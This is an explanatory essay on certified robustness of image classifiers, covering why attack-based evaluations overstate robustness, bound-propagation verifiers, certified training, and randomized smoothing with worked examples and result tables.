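# Certified robustness and the choices it leaves to the people who claim it

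## Why the choice of attack matters and what a certificate puts in its place

Certified robustness is the study of how to prove that small changes to an input cannot change a machine-learning model's answer. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that take in a picture's pixel values and return a label such as "cat" or "7". These networks can be very accurate on ordinary pictures and still mislabel a picture that someone has altered on purpose, even when it looks the same as the original to a person. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example.

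"Looks the same" is hard to define mathematically, so researchers limit the size of the change instead. The threat model is the set of changes to an input that the attacker may make. Researchers usually define it by a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a radius, which is the largest size allowed. The two most common norms are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

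In a picture of four grey pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), brightening every pixel by 0.1 is a change of size 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.2 in the ℓ2 norm, since √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2. Brightening only one pixel by 0.2 is a change of size 0.2 in both norms. An ℓ2 radius of 0.2 permits both changes, while an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 permits only the first. The gap between the norms is much wider on full-size pictures. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 change of size 1 could move one pixel by 255 brightness levels, from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

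### Testing with an attack

Everyone would like to know a network's true robust accuracy, the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every permitted change. There are far too many permitted changes to try them all, and Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) note in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* that computing the worst case exactly is intractable for neural networks in general. So people who propose a defense usually run an attack, a program that searches the permitted changes for one that fools the network.

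The best-known attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point inside the permitted set and computes the gradient of a loss, a number that rises as the network gets closer to a wrong answer. It then shifts the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If the step leads outside the permitted set, PGD moves the picture back to the nearest permitted point. It repeats this process from the new point. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), needs less computation because it takes only one step.

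A successful search shows that the network is not robust at that image, but after an unsuccessful one, as Cohen and colleagues put it, the most one can say is that a specific attack found nothing. Accuracy under attack, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly after a given attack, is therefore only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and it can be a poor one. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, attacked an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. On the same digits and under the same threat model, the same network kept about 50% accuracy under FGSM and about 18% under PGD.

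Whoever runs the test picks the algorithm, the number of steps, the number of restarts from new random points and the loss to maximize. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes published tests whose loss was such a poor stand-in for success that even a perfect search for its maximum could have missed the adversarial examples. The tester also chooses whether to use an adaptive attack, which its designer builds after seeing the finished defense, to exploit how that defense works.

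Measured accuracy also depends on how the results of different attacks are combined. Suppose two attacks each fool half of the images, but different halves. Accuracy is 50% under either attack alone, but 0% if an image counts as safe only when it survives both. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend the second method, which uses the most effective attack for each image. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that unverified implementations of attacks and unequal computing budgets also bias the results.

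*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) shows how these choices look in an ordinary paper. It used AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, but left out one of them, cut the number of steps from 100 to 40 and tested a quarter of the images. The paper explains that the omitted attack was weak against its networks and that computing time was short, and it concedes that some borderline images escape as a result. Testing fewer images could move the reported robustness in either direction, but omitting an attack and cutting the steps can hardly do anything but raise it.

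Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, called this kind of latitude researcher degrees of freedom, meaning choices in running and reporting a study that researchers can make after seeing how they affect the result. They simulated experiments in which no effect existed, so a test at the usual 5% level should have detected one 5% of the time. When they allowed four common liberties, such as adding subjects if the first result was not significant or dropping one of three conditions, at least one analysis came out significant in 61% of the simulated samples. In a real experiment, they used the same freedoms to produce the false finding that hearing "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students almost a year and a half younger. In their account, this takes no dishonesty, only ambiguity about the right decision and a wish for a particular outcome. Both are present when people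 test their own defenses. They hope the attack finds nothing, and the easiest way to get that result is to stop improving the attack. Replication also helps them less than it helps psychologists. Repeating a psychology study on new subjects tends to expose a fluke, but a weak attack will keep overstating the same defense's robustness on any number of new images.

### What happened when others chose the attack

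There is fairly good evidence of how much the choice of attack matters, because several groups have attacked published defenses themselves. Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted to the machine-learning conference ICLR for 2018. All nine claimed robustness without a proof in the white-box setting, where the attacker knows the network's design and weights. Seven of them relied on what the researchers named obfuscated gradients. Such a defense breaks the gradient that attacks such as PGD follow, so the attacks fail to find adversarial examples that still exist. The researchers' new attacks defeated six of the seven defenses completely and one partially, within the threat model each paper had set.

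One defense resized and padded each picture at random before classifying it. Its inventors' strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and they dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over those choices and reduced accuracy to 0%. They also reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean up each picture before classifying it, from a claimed 46% to 9% by substituting an easier function for the clean-up step when computing the gradient.

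A third defense, thermometer encoding, recodes each pixel value as a string of ones and zeros. The original paper claimed 80% accuracy under attack when the defense was combined with adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples. In the re-test, accuracy was 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves by itself. The paper's own results had given reason to doubt the claim. Adversarial examples made for a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full access to the defense, which should do at least as much damage, cut it only to 80%.

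The defenses in two of the nine papers held up, and both were based on adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues left out two other papers because these came with proofs.

The field largely adopted adaptive attacks as the remedy. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defenses tested with one rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defenses from the main machine-learning conferences, almost all of which had withstood adaptive attacks by their own inventors. Accuracy dropped substantially below the published figure for all thirteen, and most ended up no more robust than an undefended or baseline model. The group chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so they are not a random sample, but it chose them before knowing the results and reported every one.

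Inventors mostly made mundane mistakes, such as reusing an attack that had broken an earlier defense without asking what the new one required. Tramèr and colleagues call the problem methodological, not technical, because the tools for a proper test already existed. They also found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses, and concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. If that is right, a compulsory standard attack would take some choices away from inventors without making the resulting number trustworthy. Re-tests of language-model defenses have had similar results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve defenses, most of them with a success rate above 90%, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority.

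### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a proof that the network's prediction stays the same for every permitted change to one input, so it does not depend on the choice of attack. An attack produces only one changed input at a time, while a certificate also covers changes that no existing attack would find. Some methods obtain the proof by tracking bounds on the network's values layer by layer. Others use a statistical argument about noisy copies of the input, and their certificates have a small, stated chance of being wrong.

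A certificate guarantees that the label stays the same within the stated radius, but the label may still be wrong. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that returns one label for everything, so every input gets a certificate even though the classifier is useless. The usual summary is therefore certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that also have a certificate at the stated radius.

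Certified accuracy, true robust accuracy and accuracy under attack stand in a fixed order. Fix one network, one set of test images and one threat model, and consider three sets of images:

- C, those that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate;
- R, those that it classifies correctly under every permitted change;
- A, those that it still classifies correctly after some particular attack.

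Take any image in C. The network labels the original correctly, and by the certificate it gives the same label to every permitted variant, so all those labels are correct and the image is in R. Now take any image in R. Whatever the attack produced is one of the permitted variants, so the network labels it correctly and the image is in A. Hence C ⊆ R ⊆ A, and dividing by the number of test images gives

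certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

The argument needs the certificates to be true, and a bug or rounding error in the certifying program can make a certificate false. Raghunathan and colleagues stated the same ordering in terms of scores. For a single image, the score lead that any attack gives the wrong label is at most the lead from the best possible attack, which is at most the bound their method computes.

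The two outer numbers bracket the middle one, sometimes tightly and sometimes very loosely. The table gives brackets for five networks, one of them with two different certifiers. The last two rows come from *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark of methods that train networks to be easy to certify. All radii are in the ℓ∞ norm. MNIST is the standard set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small color photographs.

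| Network and certifier | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, radius 0.1, trained for certification (Wong and Kolter) | 94.18% | 95.89% |
| MNIST, radius 0.1, ordinary training (Wong and Kolter) | 0% | 18.32% |
| MNIST, radius 0.1, trained for and tested with their own certifier (Raghunathan and colleagues) | 65% | 85% |
| The same network, tested with Wong and Kolter's certifier | 1% | 85% |
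| CIFAR-10, radius 2/255, trained for certification (Mao and colleagues) | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| CIFAR-10, radius 2/255, adversarial training (Mao and colleagues) | about 0% | 72.41% |

For the first network, the ordering determines true robust accuracy to within two percentage points. The third and fourth rows describe the same network, so its true robustness is the same in both. The rows differ because the second certifier was much worse at finding proofs for this network, which nobody had trained with that certifier in mind. This is typical of methods that are sound, meaning they never declare a false property proved, but conservative, meaning they may fail to certify an image even though no permitted change would alter the prediction.

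The "about 0%" in the last row means that the certifying program, which Mao and colleagues allowed 1,000 seconds per image, certified none of the first ten images. The adversarially trained network could be much more robust than the one above it, or less robust, and the table doesn't show which.

So mistakes on the two sides have opposite effects. A weak attack flatters a defense, because every adversarial example it misses counts in the defense's favor. A weak but sound certifier undersells the defense, because every proof it misses counts against it. An inventor who saves effort on the attack gets a better number to publish, and one who saves effort on the certifier gets a worse one. Their own interest now pushes them toward the most careful available analysis of their own network. (It does not push them to take the same trouble over a competitor's.)

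### The hope of ending the arms race

Researchers built the first certified defenses with the record of broken ones in mind. Raghunathan and colleagues ask in their abstract, "Can we somehow end this arms race?" They presented a network with a single hidden layer and a certificate that no attack within the radius could push its error on handwritten digits above 35%. In a second paper from the same year, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) again presented certified defenses as a promising way to end the arms race. Wong and Kolter, who lowered the bound on digits to 5.8% with a deeper network, called the situation "untenable". They noted that many of the defenses at the latest ICLR had been broken before the review period ended, and argued that attackers are in effect winning where a single error has serious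 consequences. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues described a growing body of work "aiming to escape this cat-and-mouse game", and they extended certification to ImageNet, a far larger and harder set of photographs.

These papers promised to end the contest within a stated threat model. Wong and Kolter acknowledged that this leaves out many attacks, citing manufactured glasses that had fooled face-recognition software and simple rotations and shifts of a picture that had fooled image classifiers. The glasses exceed any small ℓ∞ limit, so a certificate for such a limit does not cover them.

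## Proving robustness by bound propagation

A neural network computes its scores in layers, where each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant and passes the result through a simple function. In most of the networks below, this function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The label with the highest final score becomes the prediction. To certify a correctly classified image, a verifier (a program that tries to prove or refute a property of a network) must show that the correct label outscores every other label under every permitted change to the image. Bound propagation does this by computing, layer by layer, limits on the values that the neurons can take over all permitted inputs. If the lower limit on the correct label's lead over each other label is above zero, the image is certified.

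### Interval bounds

The simplest version is interval bound propagation, or IBP, which computes a lowest and a highest possible value for every neuron. Mao and colleagues illustrate it with a toy network, y = 2 − ReLU(x1 + x2), in which each input can be anything from −1 to 1. The calculation has three steps:

1. The sum x1 + x2 is lowest when both inputs are −1 and highest when both are 1, so it lies in [−2, 2].
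2. The ReLU replaces the negative part with zero, which leaves [0, 2].
3. Subtracting from 2 swaps the ends: y is at least 2 − 2 = 0 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

So y is at least 0 for all of the infinitely many inputs. The limits also happen to be exact, since y is 0 when both inputs are 1.

A full-size layer works the same way. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes each interval by its center μ and its half-width r. A layer with weights W and constants b turns the centers into Wμ + b and the half-widths into |W|r, where |W| is W with all minus signs removed. In the toy network both weights are 1, so the half-width of the sum is 1 + 1 = 2. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. It suits the ℓ∞ norm well because an ℓ∞ radius of ε lets each pixel value vary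 independently within its own interval.

### Linear bounds

Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds when the same input reaches the output along more than one path. For example, suppose y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.6, where two separate neurons compute the two ReLUs and x lies in [−1, 1]. The neurons always have equal values, so y is always 0.6. Interval arithmetic puts each neuron in [0, 1] and gets a lower limit of 0 − 1 + 0.6 = −0.4. For y to be that low, the first neuron would have to be 0 while the second was 1, which is impossible. Because the limit is below zero, the calculation fails to prove that y is always positive. Real networks contain thousands of neurons with shared inputs, and the error builds up from layer to layer. Mao and colleagues cite earlier findings that it grows exponentially with depth.

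A method called CROWN reduces the problem by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. It then traces the lines back to the input, where terms from different paths can cancel. Between −1 and 1, the ReLU lies on or below the line (x + 1)/2, which joins its two end points. It lies on or above the line αx for any slope α from 0 to 1. A lower bound on y needs a line below the first neuron, which y adds, and a line above the second, which y subtracts:

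y ≥ αx − (x + 1)/2 + 0.6 = (α − 0.5)x + 0.1.

Over the range of x, the right-hand side is at least 0.1 − |α − 0.5|. A slope α of 0 or 1 gives a bound of −0.4, which is no better than the interval bound. With a slope of 0.5, the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.1, which is positive, so the proof succeeds. This bound is still below the true minimum of 0.6 because the upper line is 0.5 above the ReLU at x = 0.

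A large network requires choosing thousands of such slopes. A refinement called α-CROWN finds them by gradient ascent, the same kind of search that the PGD attack uses. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the search is safe because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower bound, so the highest bound found is also valid. If the search stops early, the bound is still valid but weaker than it could have been.

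### Splitting the problem

A verifier that computes one set of bounds and stops is incomplete. It returns either "proved" or "unknown", and "unknown" may mean only that the bounds were loose. A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or finds a counterexample.

Most complete verifiers now use branch and bound, which cuts a problem into pieces when the bounds on the whole are too loose. In the example, the natural place to cut is x = 0. For x below zero both neurons output 0, so y = 0.6. For x above zero both neurons output x, so y = x − x + 0.6 = 0.6. Linear bounds are exact on each half, and the lower limit rises from 0.1 to the true 0.6. (Intervals gain less from the cut. On the upper half they still give −0.4, and it takes another cut at 0.5 to bring them up to 0.1.)

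*Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the general procedure. The verifier keeps a list of subproblems, computes sound bounds on one of them, and splits it if the bounds are inconclusive. It stops when it has proved every subproblem or found a counterexample. It can split the range of the inputs, as above, or split on a neuron, so that one subproblem assumes the neuron's sum is at least zero and the other assumes it is at most zero. In either case, that neuron's ReLU becomes linear and adds no further error.

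A neuron is unstable if its sum can be positive for some permitted inputs and negative for others. Splitting on n unstable neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ subproblems, which is more than a billion when n is 30. Much of the research therefore aims to discard subproblems early. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, reduced their number by as much as 96% on some benchmarks. Their technique is now part of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines optimized slopes with branch and bound. α,β-CROWN took first place in the latest annual contest for such programs, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

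Some images take too long to verify, so whoever runs the verifier sets a timeout. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, then tried an incomplete method that needs less computation, and counted the image as attackable if both failed. They note that this may overstate the network's error.

When an exact search does finish, it can also find changes that an attack missed. In an example from Gowal and colleagues, PGD with 200 steps and 10 random restarts found no permitted change to a handwritten eight that altered a small network's label, but an exhaustive search found one that made the network label it a "two".

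### How far the choice of verifier moves the number

Chiu and colleagues ran seven verification methods on the same networks. The table shows their results for one network, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, at an ℓ2 radius of 32/255. Its accuracy under a PGD attack was 63.5%.

| Verifier | Certified accuracy | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| LipNaive (multiplies together how much each layer can amplify a change) | 0% | 0.4 s |
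| α-CROWN | 0.5% | 2.5 s |
| SDP-CROWN | 9% | 8 s |
| β-CROWN (with branch and bound) | 12.5% | 122 s |
| BICCOS (with branch and bound) | 13.5% | 123 s |
| Affine-image SDP-CROWN (the new method) | 39.5% | 25 s |
| Affine-image SDP-CROWN with branch and bound | 49% | 49 s |

The results are weak partly because the permitted changes are measured in the ℓ2 norm and so form a ball, while several of these methods enclose the values inside the network in boxes. In n dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around a ball are √n times as far from the center as the ball's surface, so the verifier has to rule out many combinations of values that can never occur.

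The network's true robust accuracy is between 49% and 63.5%. Someone who had run only α-CROWN would have reported a lower bound of 0.5%, which is correct but nearly useless.

All seven methods are sound, so the choice of verifier is a researcher degree of freedom that cannot raise any row above the true figure. A different relaxation, slope, order of splits or timeout can change which images are certified, but every certified image will still be robust. Researchers could legitimately run all seven methods and count an image as certified if any one of them succeeded. It would be misleading, however, to try seven attacks and report only the one that did the least damage.

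The claim still depends on the verifier having no bugs. It covers only the robust accuracy of one network on one set of images, and the researchers choose both the network and the images.

Longer timeouts cannot lower certified accuracy, but they may not raise it much. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compared training methods by their best combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, cutting the timeout from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left those combinations unchanged. For one method at radius 2/255, the shorter timeout reduced total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208.

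### Training networks that a verifier can handle

A good verifier is rarely enough, because ordinary and even adversarial training leave a network with too many unstable neurons. Certified training changes the network instead. For each training image, the training program computes interval bounds and takes the worst scores they allow, with the correct label at its lower limit and all other labels at their upper limits. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those scores.

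Gowal and colleagues made training with interval bounds work by slowly raising the radius from zero and gradually moving from the ordinary loss alone to an equal mix of ordinary and worst-case loss. Interval bounds are very loose for most networks, but this training produces weights for which they are fairly tight. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the share of test images without a certificate fell from the previous best of 78.22% to 67.96%. Mao and colleagues later found that, on handwritten digits at radius 0.1, training with intervals left about a third as many unstable neurons as a strong form of adversarial training.

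Tighter bounds fairly consistently make training worse, although one would expect them to improve it. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites one explanation from earlier work, that tighter relaxations make the training objective discontinuous and harder to optimize.

The best current methods train on a loss that is not a true upper bound. SABR computes intervals only for a small box around an adversarial example, not for the whole permitted set. MTL-IBP adds a fraction α of the interval loss to a fraction 1 − α of the loss on adversarial examples. Using attacks in training does not weaken the certificates, because they come from a sound verifier that checks the finished network, and they hold regardless of how it was trained.

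These looser training methods make networks harder to verify. Kaulen and colleagues list two published results for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. Linear bounds alone certified 51.35% of the images, and a complete verifier certified 63.24%. At radius 8/255, using a complete verifier instead of linear bounds alone added less than a percentage point.

### How much the attack could still matter

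A better attack could lower a network's accuracy under attack only as far as its certified accuracy. The table gives the gap between the two for six CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The first four come from Mao and colleagues, and the last two from Melis and colleagues. AD-CERT, proposed by Melis and colleagues, trains a network to imitate the outputs of an adversarially trained "teacher" while keeping its interval bounds tight. CC-DIST, an earlier method, trains the network to imitate the teacher's internal features, and its figures come from Melis and colleagues' own retraining.

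| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (adversarial training) | 88.67% | about 0% | 72.41% | about 72 |
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% | 0.11 |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 65.56% | 1.95 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% | 3.28 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 68.39% | 3.31 |
| CC-DIST | 81.04% | 59.80% | 69.97% | 10.17 |

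For the IBP network, the choice of attack hardly matters, because the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is only 0.11 points, or about 11 of the 10,000 test images. For MTL-IBP, the gap is about 330 images. A complete verifier can narrow the gap from both sides, since its proofs raise certified accuracy and its counterexamples lower accuracy under attack. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) solves for the worst case inside a branch-and-bound search. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, its estimates of how far the correct label's lead can fall were much tighter than PGD's.

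We can also use the brackets to tell which comparisons between networks are safe. MTL-IBP's lower limit of 64.41% is well above IBP's upper limit of 56.10%, so the MTL-IBP network is more robust on these images whatever attack is used. AD-CERT's certified accuracy is five points higher than CC-DIST's, but its accuracy under attack is one and a half points lower. CC-DIST's bracket therefore contains all of AD-CERT's, and either network could be the more robust.

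The PGD network's "about 0%" should be read with the most care, because it rests on the ten images mentioned earlier, all of which timed out. Mao and colleagues had good reason to stop at ten, since running 10,000 images at 1,000 seconds each would take one machine nearly four months. But a timeout is neither a proof nor a counterexample, so it gives no evidence of how many of the ten are robust. The sample is also small. Even if the verifier could certify a quarter of all the test images, it would fail on all ten in a random sample about 6% of the time.

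Another result from Chiu and colleagues shows that a verifier can certify nothing even when a network is robust on most images. They tested a network for handwritten digits at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3. β-CROWN and BICCOS averaged 150 seconds per image, the full time limit, and certified none. The new method took about five seconds per image and certified 82.5% of them, close to the network's 84% accuracy under attack.

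Adversarial training has a good record against later attacks, which is a reason to expect the PGD-trained network's true robust accuracy to be nearer 72% than zero. But this is still a judgment about attacks, of the kind that certificates are supposed to make unnecessary.

### The price in accuracy and in size

A network that a verifier can handle usually makes more mistakes on unaltered pictures. Mao and colleagues' standard architecture, a convolutional network with seven layers, reaches 91.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, compared with 88.67% after adversarial training and 79.21% with AD-CERT in the table above. For handwritten digits at radius 0.1, ordinary accuracy barely drops, from 99.50% with ordinary training to 99.25% with AD-CERT, which has 98.53% certified accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, ordinary training reaches 47.96%. At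 a radius of only 1/255, AD-CERT has 40.06% ordinary and 28.19% certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues, who retuned older methods, reached 39.75% ordinary and 30.67% certified accuracy with MTL-IBP.

The loss of accuracy from certified training rises steeply with the radius. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AD-CERT has 53.69% ordinary accuracy and 35.84% certified accuracy. Its teacher, an adversarially trained network, has 73.55% ordinary accuracy and 41.99% accuracy under attack. The teacher is the better choice for anyone who trusts the attack, since it is ahead on both measures. The certified network gives up 20 points of ordinary accuracy for a guarantee that covers about a third of the images, which is a large sacrifice unless a single undetected failure would be very harmful.

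Gowal and colleagues certified 32.04% at this radius in 2018, and eight years of work on interval training have since added less than four points. A network called SortNet does better, with 40.39% certified and 54.84% ordinary accuracy, but it relies on a special architecture that limits how much any change to the input can move the output.

Network size is the other constraint. The tightest general relaxations use semidefinite programming, and Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit for these at about 10,000 neurons. Linear bounds can run on networks with millions of neurons but may be too loose at that size to certify anything. In 2018 Gowal and colleagues trained what was then the largest network with a meaningful certified accuracy, using ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Its certified accuracy was 6.13% at a radius of 1/255.

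The networks used in verifier competitions are still small. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters for CIFAR-100 and 3.6 million for Tiny ImageNet. It also lists VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its test cases let the attacker change only one pixel. Vision transformers, a newer design, are even harder to verify. The team that proposed the competition's two vision transformers deliberately made them shallow and narrow, with two and three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters each. They classify about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and the competition tests them at a radius of 1/255.

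## Certifying by randomized smoothing and reading its failure probability

On large networks, bound propagation gives bounds that are too loose or take too long to compute. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it uses only the network's answers. A program makes thousands of copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the network on them and returns the label with the most votes. If the majority is large, a small change to the original picture cannot overturn it, and Cohen and colleagues proved how large that change can be. Their proof assumes nothing about the network's design, so they could certify a 50-layer classifier on full-resolution ImageNet photographs.

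The program only samples the votes, so every certificate has a small chance of being false. That chance stays small only if the person running the program follows rules for drawing the noise and deciding when to stop sampling.

### The theorem and why it holds

The original network is the base classifier, f. Gaussian noise shifts each pixel value by an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ, the noise level. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the label that f is most likely to return on a noisy copy of the input.

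Suppose f returns the top label with probability p, and p is more than one half. Then g returns the same label for every changed picture at an ℓ2 distance of less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations. A share p of a bell curve lies below the point that is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its middle, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The radius grows with the noise level and with the size of the majority. (The general form of the theorem also uses the runner-up's probability, q, and gives the radius as half of σ times Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q). The simpler formula assumes the worst, which is that all the other votes go to one label.)

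To see why this holds, imagine an opponent who designs the base classifier. It must label 99% of the noisy copies of some picture "cat", but can label the other 1% "dog". The opponent wants "dog" to win the vote once the picture has moved by some change δ. Moving the picture shifts its cloud of noisy copies by δ, so the opponent should place the "dog" region where the shifted cloud is densest relative to the original. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, this ratio of densities rises steadily in the direction of δ and stays constant at right angles to it. The opponent's best design is therefore a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with "dog" on the far side. This follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests.

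To leave 99% of the cloud on the "cat" side, the boundary has to lie 2.33σ from the original picture. After a change of size ‖δ‖, the share of "cat" votes is Φ(2.33 − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half until the picture reaches the boundary. With σ = 0.5, the boundary is 1.16 away. A change of size 1 leaves "cat" with at least 63% of the votes, while a change of size 1.5 could cut its share to 25%. Any real network with the same p gives "cat" at least as large a share as the opponent's design does.

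Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone, because the opponent's classifier fails just beyond it. A particular network may still be much more robust than its certificate guarantees, as can also happen with a conservative verifier. They constructed a base classifier whose smoothed version gives the same label everywhere, although the formula certifies only a tiny radius at one point.

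### The procedure

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it. Cohen and colleagues' procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the noise level σ, the sampling budget N and the failure probability α. The usual values are N = 100,000 and α = 0.001.
2. Run the base classifier on a small first sample of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most common label as a guess at the top class.
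3. Draw N fresh noisy copies and count the votes for that label.
4. Compute the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on p. Roughly, this is the smallest true share at which so high a count would still occur with probability α.
5. If the bound is above one half, report the label and a radius of σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The bound exceeds the true p with probability at most α, so the procedure returns a false certificate with at most that probability. A wrong guess in the second step is harmless, because that label will usually fail to get a majority and the program will abstain.

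The table works through some possible counts at α = 0.001.

| Votes for the guessed label | Lower bound on p | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 50,400 of 100,000 | 0.499 | none (abstain) |
| 60,000 of 100,000 | 0.595 | 0.24σ |
| 99,000 of 100,000 | 0.9890 | 2.29σ |
| 1,000 of 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 100,000 of 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |

Small samples aren't better, even though the unanimous vote of 1,000 gives a larger radius than the 99% vote of 100,000. An image with a true share of 99% would almost never get a unanimous vote of 1,000. It would typically get about 990 votes, for a radius of 1.98σ. The radius for the same image would typically be 2.29σ with 100,000 votes and 2.33σ with unlimited votes.

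N also caps the radius. Even if f returned the same label for every possible picture, the lower bound on p from N votes would be only α^(1/N). Plots of certified accuracy against radius therefore fall suddenly to zero at the cap. Each tenfold increase in N raises the cap by less than the one before, from 2.46σ at 1,000 votes to 3.20σ at 10,000, 3.81σ at 100,000 and 4.35σ at a million. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) shows that changing N can reverse which of two classifiers has the larger average radius.

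### Choosing the noise level

More noise raises the cap but makes the pictures harder to recognize. Training on noisy pictures helps, and Cohen and colleagues found that it works best when the training noise matches the noise used for voting. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with N = 100,000, with the cap, 3.81σ, in the second column.

| σ | Largest possible radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
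|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

Each row describes a different classifier. Someone who reports the best figure in each column (61%, 43%, 22% and 14%) is describing a classifier that doesn't exist, because no single noise level achieves all four.

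The cap can also be used to check published figures. The summary table in Cohen and colleagues' paper lists σ = 0.5 as the best noise level for certifying ImageNet images at radius 2.0, with 19% certified accuracy and 57% ordinary accuracy. This must be an error, because the cap at σ = 0.5 is 1.91. Their full results show 0% certified accuracy at that radius for σ = 0.5 and 19% for σ = 1.0, where ordinary accuracy is 44%.

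### Which classifier the certificate covers

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g. The base classifier f may be as easy to fool as any other network, so if a company certifies g but runs f on its customers' pictures, the certificate doesn't cover f's predictions.

The smoothed classifier g takes a vote for every prediction. Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. A prediction without a radius needs fewer votes, and took 0.15 seconds with 100 of them. Their prediction program abstains when the vote is too close. It abstained on 12% of pictures when it used 100 votes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

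This program only estimates the ideal classifier g by counting a limited number of votes, and an attacker can exploit the difference. A change just inside the certified radius can leave the vote almost tied, in which case the program will often abstain even though g still returns the right label. Where an abstention does harm, as it might in a moving car, the ordinary certificate offers less protection than it seems to. Cohen and colleagues point out that one could prove a variant of the theorem with a safety margin in the vote, which would certify a smaller radius.

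### Probabilistic and deterministic guarantees

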